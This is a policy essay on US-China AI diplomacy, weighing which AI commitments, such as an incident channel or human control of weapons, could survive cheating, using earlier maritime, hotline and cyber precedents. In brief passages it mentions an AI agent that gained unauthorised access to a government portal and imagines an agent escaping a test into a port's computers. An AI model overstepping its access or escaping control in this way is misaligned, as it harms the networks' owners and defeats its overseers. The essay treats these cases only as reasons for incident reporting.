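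In November 2014 the two governments added rules for encounters between ships in a memorandum, which they extended to aircraft in September 2015. The memorandum is not legally binding and mostly repeats international practice on signals and safe distances. Dangerous encounters continued. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer Decatur in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

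A month later Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in California, and American commanders soon reported that risky intercepts had fallen sharply. The written rules had not changed since 2015, so they cannot explain both the rise and the fall. Orders from Beijing are a better explanation. This is one encouraging sign, since it suggests that China's leaders can control their pilots when they want to. But all these figures are American, and the Pentagon decided which intercepts were risky.

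### Calls that nobody answers

The two presidents had a hotline from 1998, and the two defence ministries agreed to set up their own in 2008. Chinese officials have often declined to use these links when the Americans most wanted to talk. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would not take his calls. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained in 2021 that the hotlines rang in empty rooms. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, but Beijing refused. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

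The silence may have an innocent explanation. An officer who answers the phone has to say something, and in China he can hardly do so before the party's leaders have settled on a position. The teletype between Washington and Moscow suited a slow bureaucracy better because a written message can wait for an answer.

Phone calls between military leaders have sometimes worked. In the autumn of 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October to say that none was coming. He called again in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. No attack came, as Milley had said, but we cannot know whether China would have done anything dangerous without the calls.

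Beijing has also punished Washington by cancelling talks. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled the next meeting under the 1998 agreement, along with talks between commanders and between defence officials, and suspended cooperation on drugs, migrants, crime and the climate. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts, and in April 2024 officers met in Honolulu under the 1998 agreement for the first time since December 2021. They have continued to meet under Donald Trump.

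Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue from the maritime talks that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in it. The agreement has outlasted the careers of most of its negotiators. But the talks stopped for more than two years during the worst run of intercepts. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, held their yearly review a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan.

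### Why China might not want safer patrols

Rules for safe encounters protected Soviet ships as well as American ones, because Soviet ships trailed American carriers around the world and listened for signals off the American coast. For a long time China's navy lacked this reason to want such rules. Its ships seldom went near the United States, while American ships and planes regularly watched China's coast. In June 2023 China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away from waters and airspace near China. Someone who holds this view may see rules for safe encounters as permission for American patrols.

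Suppose each patrol benefits the United States by 1 and harms China by 1, and a collision would harm each side by 60. Without rules, a patrol has a 2% chance of ending in a collision, an expected loss of 1.2 for the United States, so it stays away. With rules, the chance falls to 1% and the expected loss to 0.6, so patrolling becomes worthwhile. China then loses an expected 1.6 from each patrol instead of nothing, so it is better off without rules that make the sea safer.

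The argument works only if danger keeps the Americans away, and it has not. They resumed their flights after the collision in 2001 and kept flying through the 180 intercepts. If a patrol is worth 2 to the United States instead of 1, the Americans will patrol with or without rules, and China loses 2.2 per patrol without rules and 1.6 with them. China also has more to gain from rules that protect foreign ships now that its navy has grown and its own ships have watched American exercises near Hawaii and sailed off Alaska.

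Beijing's habit of cancelling talks makes more sense if it believes that the Americans, who do most of the patrolling, need the talks more. If both governments valued them equally, cancelling them to punish Washington would hurt China just as much. If an AI agreement helped one side much more than the other, the side that gained less could likewise suspend it as punishment.

### The promise not to steal trade secrets

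The 2015 cyber agreement is the closest precedent for an AI agreement, since it limited conduct that is easy to hide and hard to attribute. American companies had complained for years that Chinese government hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with such thefts, and in August 2015 American newspapers reported that Barack Obama was preparing sanctions. Xi Jinping, who was due in Washington the next month, sent a senior security official ahead to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies.

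The promise did not cover ordinary spying, such as the theft of records on some 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, which the Americans had discovered in spring 2015. Washington spied on foreign governments too and did not want to stop. It said it did not steal secrets for American companies, so by its own account it gave up only the sanctions it had threatened.

The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by 72 groups it linked to China had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. The fall began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the promise, which makes it hard to credit the promise for it. FireEye pointed to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, publicity about the hacking, and American pressure. Xi was also fighting corruption, and some army hackers had been selling their services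 on the side. Another security company, CrowdStrike, said that hackers it tied to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the promise, starting the next day.

FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and much of the hacking was moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful. Suppose FireEye detected 60% of intrusions in 2013 but only 20% in 2016. Then 60 detected intrusions in 2013 would mean 100 actual ones, and 10 in 2016 would mean 50. Actual intrusions would have fallen by half, while detected intrusions fell by more than 80%. A limit on AI could also seem more effective than it was if it led cheaters to hide their violations better.

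By 2018 American officials said the 2015 promise had failed. The US Trade Representative concluded that year that the theft had never really stopped. In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was well beyond the promise's bounds. In December the Justice Department charged two men with working for Chinese state security in a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The deputy attorney general called the campaign a breach of the promise.

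Beijing may have cheated from the start and only become harder to detect, or it may have held back for a while and stopped doing so as relations soured and it had less to lose, with Washington imposing tariffs from the middle of 2018. The December charges support the first explanation for at least some of the hackers, because the campaign they described began before the promise and continued well after it. The second may still be true of others. Even on a sceptical view, the United States probably got some reduction in theft for a year or two, and it stayed free to impose sanctions afterwards. The promise was therefore worth having, but the United States would have been unwise to give up anything valuable in return for it.

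### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments called the meeting "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024) reported in China Daily, a state-run newspaper. At the meeting, the Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the talks, while the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* sees a difference of purpose here, with Washington wanting to manage particular risks and Beijing treating the talks more as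 a way to steady the whole relationship, much as the two countries had used climate talks. If that is right, Beijing would be inclined to stop talking about AI whenever the wider relationship went wrong, as it did with climate in 2022.

Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, met Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in August 2024. The Chinese account of the meeting, which Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on* translated at the time, pointed to a second round of talks, but none took place under Biden. Asia Society attributes the end of the Geneva talks mainly to how the governments had staffed them. The American team and the State Department post that one of its leaders had held both ended with the change of president. The talks stopped without China walking out or either side breaking a promise.

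The talks helped produce one result. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In 2026, Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It is one of the promises that neither side gains by breaking. It required no change from the United States, since the Pentagon had adopted the same policy in 2022, and no Chinese leader is likely to want a machine to make that decision for him.

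The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government can keep it while relying on AI to watch for incoming missiles or recommend targets. If such a system wrongly reported an attack, a human would still make the final decision, but with bad information and very little time. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing has suggested working out common limits for these systems because he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic.

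### From "AI protocols" to an incident channel

The two governments did not formally discuss the risks of AI again for more than two years. Trump then visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A foreign ministry spokesperson said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, but did not say what it would cover, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "AI protocols" to keep powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups, and thought talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

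One reason for the new interest was Mythos, an Anthropic model with such strong hacking skills that the company at first released it only to a few users. Lizzi Lee, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, wrote that Chinese officials first dismissed it as hype, then began to worry that American companies would build such tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese networks exposed. Fear of being hit by a rival's runaway model gives Beijing its own reason to want a warning, which it lacked in the case of American patrols.

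Chinese scholars supported talks but wanted to keep them narrow. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favoured exchanges on incidents and testing methods but wrote, according to aisafetychina, that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into rules the United States had drawn up alone.

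The wait for talks lasted four months instead of four to eight weeks. By July, sources expected them in September, shortly before Xi's visit to the United States, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They took place the weekend before the summit, alongside trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, and Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)).

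At the summit, the two presidents agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ in small ways. The table lists these differences and those from November.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
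| Status, September | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Human control, November | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should always remain under human control |

The name "super intelligence" comes from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese announcement, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives in full, does not use it. This probably does not matter much, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. It could matter later if the two governments write down which systems they have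 to report on, since most researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that far surpasses humans. It is also a small example of one government announcing an agreement that the other did not follow.

The Chinese announcement added that the two armed forces would "as soon as possible" conclude a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. In an Associated Press report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, described such working-level arrangements as an attempt to make stability last longer. They would at least depend less on the two presidents getting along.

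Xi and Trump wanted different things from AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted limits. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump has called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, and he said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He could accept a channel for incidents because it would not slow anyone down.

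### What Bessent said Xi agreed to

On 10 November, nine days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also hoped to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. On 20 November, back from China, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and counted this among the trip's main achievements.

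He put it three ways in the same interview, AsiaOne reported. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are quite different promises. Suppose a general orders an attack, and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets for two hours. This satisfies the last version because a human launched the operation, but it breaks the first because the drones are making military decisions without human involvement.

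The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the official report in Chinese, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication, guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. It does not mention military decisions. It lists human control among Xi's own remarks, next to his wishes on Taiwan and trade, rather than as something the two men agreed on. The only agreement it describes is an action plan for the relationship in general, which Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also mentions.

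Bessent's account may still be true. Xi's sentence is compatible with it, and the Chinese may have preferred not to publish a promise about their armed forces. But a government that wanted to hold Beijing to the promise would have only an American official's account of it, whereas both governments had published the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. The November understanding covers much more but is much less well documented. On the day the presidents met, the news was mostly about their disagreement, as in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

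### The disputes that went on at the same time

American agencies published their accusation of industrial-scale distillation on 8 September, less than two weeks before the talks on AI. Distillation is a common technique and not itself illegal. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice when the subject came up in July. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason the Chinese had narrowed the gap, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The governments therefore disagree about whether the conduct is wrong and about how much of it there is, and evidence would not settle the first question.

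On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, a company would need permission to run a restricted model on computers abroad, though foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and companies that publish their models openly would get simpler licences. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. If the final rules made Chinese companies publish less, American analysts would lose one of their best ways to track China's progress.

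Washington tightened its own controls a month later. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including rented ones. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, remained the best that China could buy with a licence. The Chinese have ordered very few. Washington had approved sales by May, but Beijing held them up because, according to specialists on DigiChina's panel, some officials feared becoming dependent on American technology. This weakens the idea that the United States could trade chips for Chinese restraint, since Beijing may not want the chips.

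None of these measures broke the September understandings on AI, which oblige the two governments only to talk and to set up a channel. Beijing objected that the chip rule went against what the two sides had agreed, but the presidents still met, and Bessent came home with what he regarded as a new promise on AI. By contrast, a single visit to Taiwan in August 2022 stopped the military talks. So far, the two governments have kept AI safety separate from their dispute over chips better than many people expected.

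That may be because they have other things to protect. In September they extended their tariff truce by only two months, and according to AsiaOne its future probably depends on a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Neither president would want to spoil that meeting over an AI channel that places no burden on him. The channel would face a harder test if one of them no longer expected to gain anything from the other, or if a crisis over Taiwan made silence a useful way to show anger.

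### Three things that are still unknown

It is unclear whether the exchange that both governments promised for November took place. Bessent had said that the meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, and the presidents did talk about AI there, so either government could count that conversation. But the official Chinese report does not describe a session of the dialogue, and a few remarks between presidents are not an exchange of testing methods between specialists. This is the easiest promise to check. If the exchange did not happen, officials missed a deadline they had set only two months earlier, which would not be very surprising after the summer's delays.

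Nobody outside the two governments knows whether the channel works either. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report. In mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details would matter in an incident like the one in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, the company might need days to find out what had happened, and the US government might not hear of it until later. The government would then have to decide whether to send a warning at once, when it knew almost nothing, or wait and risk the Chinese finding the intruder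 first and taking it for a spy. Somebody in Beijing would also need the authority to read the warning and reply, even at three in the morning, and that step failed in 2001 and 2023.

The military promise is the hardest to check. Each government could claim to keep it without changing anything, because each already interprets human control loosely. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a human to approve every attack. China told the United Nations in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. Among other criteria, the weapon had to be impossible to switch off.

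Even a clear rule requiring human involvement in targeting would be hard for outsiders to verify. An officer who has to approve 300 targets in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each. He is involved in every decision but may do no more than press a button. A foreign intelligence service might learn something from training manuals, exercises or the way an army buys its software, but it could not tell from the damage after a strike whether anyone had thought about the decision beforehand.

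## Which AI commitments could survive expected cheating

A promise that nobody can check may still last if breaking it gains little. Four tests help to show which promises on AI could work with a rival that will sometimes cheat:

- how much one breach would gain
- how likely the other side is to notice it in time to respond
- how often a side that complies would seem to be cheating
- what the promise is worth to a side that keeps it while its rival cheats.

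A simple ratio captures the last test. Let R be what a promise is worth to each side when both keep it, and S what it is worth to a side that keeps it while the other cheats. A side is better off with the promise than without it if the rival cheats in a smaller share of rounds than

R/(R − S).

For the standard example, this again gives a limit of two rounds in three. If the victim lost 18 instead of 1 from each breach, the limit would be one round in ten. If keeping the promise is beneficial even while the rival cheats, there is no limit.

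### Warnings about accidents

Ruhl (2024) argued for a hotline in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published within three weeks of the Geneva talks and more than two years before Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has since published more detailed plans. Godek and Elmgren proposed a standing dialogue that would define AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set notice procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee the dialogue's subgroups, and the governments would add these in phases for technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

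Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026) limits the notices to sudden events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The notices would not cover gradual problems, and other channels would deal with clear attacks by one government on the other. The paper follows *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, in treating routine information exchange, notice of an incident and the response to it as separate activities.

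Notices would be voluntary, and the agreement would come up for renewal. Civilian agencies would run the channel, because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts most. Elmgren and Koh found the existing links too slow and too political. Calls on the defence ministries' telephone link require 48 hours' notice, and Beijing did not answer the presidents' hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A later IAPS memo recommends a standard written template for notices.

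Some warnings are in the sender's own interest. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network by accident. If the United States admits it, the embarrassment does 1 unit of harm to American interests. If it gives no warning and China finds the agent and mistakes the intrusion for an attack, the harm is 5 units. Washington should send the warning if it thinks the chance of such a mistake is above 20%, even if Beijing never reports its own accidents.

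By the same reasoning, governments will probably hide accidents inside their own laboratories, where foreign spies are unlikely to see them, even though these accidents may offer the most useful lessons. Beijing might also demand concessions in return for taking part. Elmgren and Koh thought the best protection against this was for both sides to fear accidents about equally, and they saw signs that this was starting to happen.

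### Human control and rules for drones

The Lima promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons can last without inspectors, because neither side gains by breaking it. A similar promise about other major operations is harder to keep, and it is most likely to fail in the wars it is meant for, when a few seconds could decide a battle. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) describes the fear that combat will become too fast for people to control, a point some Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity". An army might then hand decisions to machines because it expects the enemy to do so. The enemy could not detect this from outside, and the side that kept its word might lose.

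CNAS proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled partly on the 1972 rules for warships. Outsiders cannot inspect a drone's software, but they can see how it behaves when it meets their forces. Armed forces could also mark drones with lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, tell each other when drones might enter disputed areas, and use a hotline when something goes wrong.

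Ideally, such rules would hurt whoever broke them. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. CNAS also drew on prize law, which governed how warships and privateers far from home could treat the ships they met. Submarines undermined it in the First World War because surfacing to obey it made them easy to attack.

Countries could agree that their autonomous weapons will fire only when fired upon. If every country followed this rule and no machine made mistakes, nobody would fire first. But suppose drones from two countries meet 20 times a day, and in one encounter in 10,000 a drone wrongly detects an attack. A drone would then fire first about once every 500 days, even though both governments had given the right orders. The other side would see it as a deliberate breach.

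Shugart's later report for CNAS (2024) recommends giving uncrewed craft a way to signal that their operators have lost control. It also suggests exclusion zones for armed craft and a ban on nuclear weapons aboard them, and says a country could adopt such principles alone. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that governments should agree on rules now, while they can still shape the technology. However, an article in War on the Rocks reports, based on scenario exercises, that such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis. They probably suit peacetime patrols better.

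### Keeping dangerous tools from criminals

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, saw preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists as the best area for early cooperation. A government that let such groups obtain a dangerous model would endanger its own hospitals and banks, so it has little to gain by breaking a promise to stop them, unless it tolerates hackers who attack only foreigners. The other side would often notice a breach only after an attack, and could not tell from the attack whether the government had been complicit, careless or unlucky.

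A country's safeguards are useful even if its rival has none. If Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, American safeguards can keep the most dangerous tools from criminals for about that long, even if criminals later get equivalent tools from China.

China's habit of publishing its models makes this promise harder to define. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, noted that users can download such models and change them without the developer's knowledge. They favoured joint work on making open models safer but opposed pressing China to stop releasing them. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold it back, and Washington encourages open models at home.

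Xiao also suggested voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both countries would consider unacceptable, a list of protected infrastructure, compatible watermarks for AI-generated content, and cooperation against fraud and deepfakes. If the lists applied to governments as well as criminals, they would have the same weakness as the 2015 promise on trade secrets, because a spy agency could gain a lot by breaking them and hide that it had done so. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that nuclear and biological risks may be easier to discuss than hacking, partly because of Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure.

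Xiao's other two areas were malfunctions and wider social effects. For malfunctions, each government would start by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, and a joint group of specialists would meet regularly to compare tests. Xiao thought social effects, such as harm to children and lost jobs, might be the least sensitive subject. Neither side could gain much by cheating on social effects, but talks about them would do little to prevent a military accident.

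### Safety research that rivals can share

Rivals that share safety research may help each other compete. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses each area for four risks: cooperation might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, such as by planting a back door.

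They considered verification one of the two more suitable areas, because a method for proving how much computing power a training run used does not make the model any better. One side could build in a weakness that let it fake compliance, but the two could reduce this risk by publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws. The other was shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, because they mostly write down what both sides already know. Governments and companies might still try to bend the standards in their own favour.

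Bucknall and colleagues thought shared infrastructure and methods for testing models were riskier. Researchers can also make models more capable with a computing cluster built for safety work. Tests for dangerous abilities may include techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and they give a developer who wants those abilities a score to aim for. But Bucknall and colleagues did not advise against all cooperation in these areas. Tests for false or biased answers and general testing software reveal little sensitive information.

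Their verdicts cover the risks of sharing but not its benefits. A partner can also cheat by keeping its best work to itself. If both sides stay with the safer subjects, a partner would gain little by withholding work, but the other side would find it hard to tell whether it was hiding something or had nothing more to offer. Sometimes it makes sense to share anyway. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Safer Soviet weapons benefited Americans even if the Soviets offered nothing in return.

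MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, propose a US-China dialogue based entirely on measures each government would take regardless of what the other did. Specialists would meet regularly to compare how they test models for hacking, weapons and reliability risks before release, and how they reduce those risks. Each government would then adopt whatever it found useful. Chip controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the Lima statement as a precedent, because the governments negotiated when and how to announce their policies, not whether to follow them.

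MacCarthy and Schonander rejected more ambitious plans. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted the talks to lead to constraints on AI development in both countries, and the analyst Paul Triolo hoped for agreed red lines on matters such as hacking and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought red lines might come later, once some trust had returned. Cheating is hardly possible under their approach because neither country has promised restraint, but the approach cannot slow a race for the same reason.

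Observers disagree about where such talks should lead. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends starting with easy exchanges of information and working up to deeper technical and political cooperation. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts crisis channels but warns against working up to deeper cooperation, arguing that enforceable limits on American companies would let other countries catch up. Both would begin with talks that impose no limits on anyone, so the disagreement matters less at the start.

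### Training notices, limits and pauses

Advance notice of large training runs would be the first real test of openness about AI development. A government that hid a run could surprise its rival with the result. The rival might notice unusual activity at a data centre, but could easily mistake ordinary use for a hidden run. A side that gave notice while the other cheated would reveal its schedule and learn nothing in return, which would probably be a modest loss.

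The US government may not learn of a training run in time to announce it beforehand. According to Asia Society, a June 2026 executive order encourages but does not require American developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. By then the main training is usually over. To promise advance notice, the US would therefore need either a new law or the companies' cooperation.

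A government could exceed a limit on computing power by using chips abroad, even if inspectors counted every chip in both countries. IAPS reports that Chinese developers already rent large amounts of advanced American computing power from data centres outside China. If China had a limit of 100 units, used 95 at home and rented 20 elsewhere, it would be 15% over, but inspectors in China would find nothing wrong. A workable limit would have to apply to users as well as chips, which requires help from the countries that host the data centres. If the United States lost 18 from a hidden breach, it would also have to expect compliance in at least nine rounds out of ten.

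A pause is the most demanding of these promises, and the one a rival would gain the most by secretly breaking. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged the two governments to use their September talks to discuss slowing the most advanced AI development. Gan's example suggests that even a well-monitored pause may become too costly to police within two years.

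The table ranks the promises roughly from most to least likely to survive cheating. The order and every entry with an asterisk are judgments.

| Promise | Gain from one breach | Chance of being noticed in time | Compliance looks like cheating | Worth if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Almost none* | Very low | Seldom* | Almost unchanged* |
| Notice of incidents that cross borders | Small* | High* | Often, because companies may report late | Positive* |
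| Exchange of safety methods in low-risk areas | Small* | Low* | Often* | Slightly positive* |
| Keeping dangerous tools from criminals | Small* | Low before an attack* | Often* | Positive for a time* |
| Notice of large training runs | Moderate* | Moderate* | Often* | Slightly negative* |
| Human control of other major operations | Large in a war* | Very low | Sometimes* | Negative in a war* |
| Limits on computing power | Large* | Moderate, if new tools work* | Sometimes* | Negative, perhaps severely* |
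| A pause | Possibly decisive* | Moderate, then falling* | Sometimes* | Severely negative* |

### An incident agreement in use

An agreement on serious incidents could combine the IAPS proposals with private complaints and short punishments. It could run for two years, and the governments could renew it. Each side would send a written notice within 24 hours of learning about an accident that could reach the other's networks. Either side could also send a private query about a suspicious event, which the other would have to acknowledge within 12 hours and answer within ten days.

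An unanswered query counts as a failure, as does an answer that later proves false, but a late notice does not. If one country fails twice in a year, the other may suspend their technical meetings for three months. Emergency notices and queries continue, because stopping them would expose both countries to more accidents. The deadlines and penalties are illustrative.

Suppose an American company accidentally lets an agent escape from a test on a Friday night, and the agent enters the computers of a port in Shanghai. Chinese engineers find it on Saturday. The company notices on Monday and tells the US government on Thursday. Such a delay would not be unusual. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes rules that give companies two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity.

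American silence could be more alarming than it would have been without the agreement. Suppose Chinese analysts start out thinking an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington normally gives prompt warning of 80% of accidents and no warning of attacks, then after hearing nothing they should lower their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. If Beijing asks, Washington can reply on Sunday that it knows of no such operation and is asking the companies, and on Thursday it can explain how to shut the agent out.

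Queries also reduce unfair punishment. Suppose six suspicious events a year lead back to the United States, and even an honest American government misses the deadline for notice in 30% of them. If two missed deadlines in a year triggered a suspension, that government would face a suspension in 58% of years. If good answers to queries cut missed deadlines to 5% of events, it would face one in only 3% of years.

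Suppose criminals steal a model from a Chinese company and Beijing does not disclose the theft. Four months later, American investigators link the model to a series of bank thefts. Washington sends a query and Beijing denies that the model was stolen, but a former employee then produces the report on the theft that the company had sent to the Chinese authorities. The false answer counts as one failure, and a second within a year would allow a suspension.

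The United States has missed four months of warning, but it would have had no warning without the agreement either. Concealment does extra harm only if American agencies relied on the notices and stopped looking for stolen models themselves.

The suspension is a weak deterrent. If Beijing lied about half of six events a year and Washington exposed half of the lies, a suspension would follow in 47% of years. If three months of technical meetings are worth 1 to Beijing, it would lose only about 0.4 a year more by lying than by being honest. A government with a strong reason to hide an incident would accept that loss. The agreement therefore works mainly for accidents that the other side is likely to discover and misread.

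Suppose a confrontation over Taiwan sets off a political crisis and Beijing cancels the technical meetings. Washington can no longer punish Beijing by suspending them, and queries go unanswered. Washington should still send notices, because a misreading would now be more dangerous. If a misreading would do the United States 50 units of harm instead of 5, a notice is worth sending when the chance of a misreading is above 2%. Chinese officials can read a written notice without seeming to reward Washington with a conversation.

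A crisis also gives both sides more reason to lie. A government could send a notice that disguises an attack as an accident, so the recipient should block the intruder first and judge the explanation later. If the two-year term ends during the crisis, neither leader may want to sign a renewal, so an automatic six-month extension would give them time. When they renew, they could drop any queries left unanswered during the crisis, so that neither has to admit fault before the channel can work again.

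### Who would send the warning

Such an agreement needs officials who understand an AI incident and have the authority to report it. Asia Society finds that neither government has combined that expertise and authority. In the United States, the main expertise is at CAISI, which tests models under voluntary agreements with leading companies but cannot stop a release. The White House forced out CAISI's new head in April 2026, after four days in the job, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its test results.

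China's foreign ministry usually handles such talks, but it lacks the technical staff and the rank to direct other agencies. China also has no direct equivalent of CAISI. The closest body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions that does not test models itself, but some of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner.

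Elmgren and Koh suggested that the State Department run the American end of the channel with help from CAISI, since the department already runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction link. On the Chinese end, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, or let that agency lead, which might be faster. Asia Society thinks the agency's warnings are likely to reach the top leadership quickly, because Cai Qi, one of Xi's closest aides, oversees the cyberspace system.

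Common definitions may be easier to find. China's cybersecurity standards body has already sorted incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and ranked their severity, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Some categories cover content problems, which Washington would probably not want to report, but others cover data leaks and cyberattacks.

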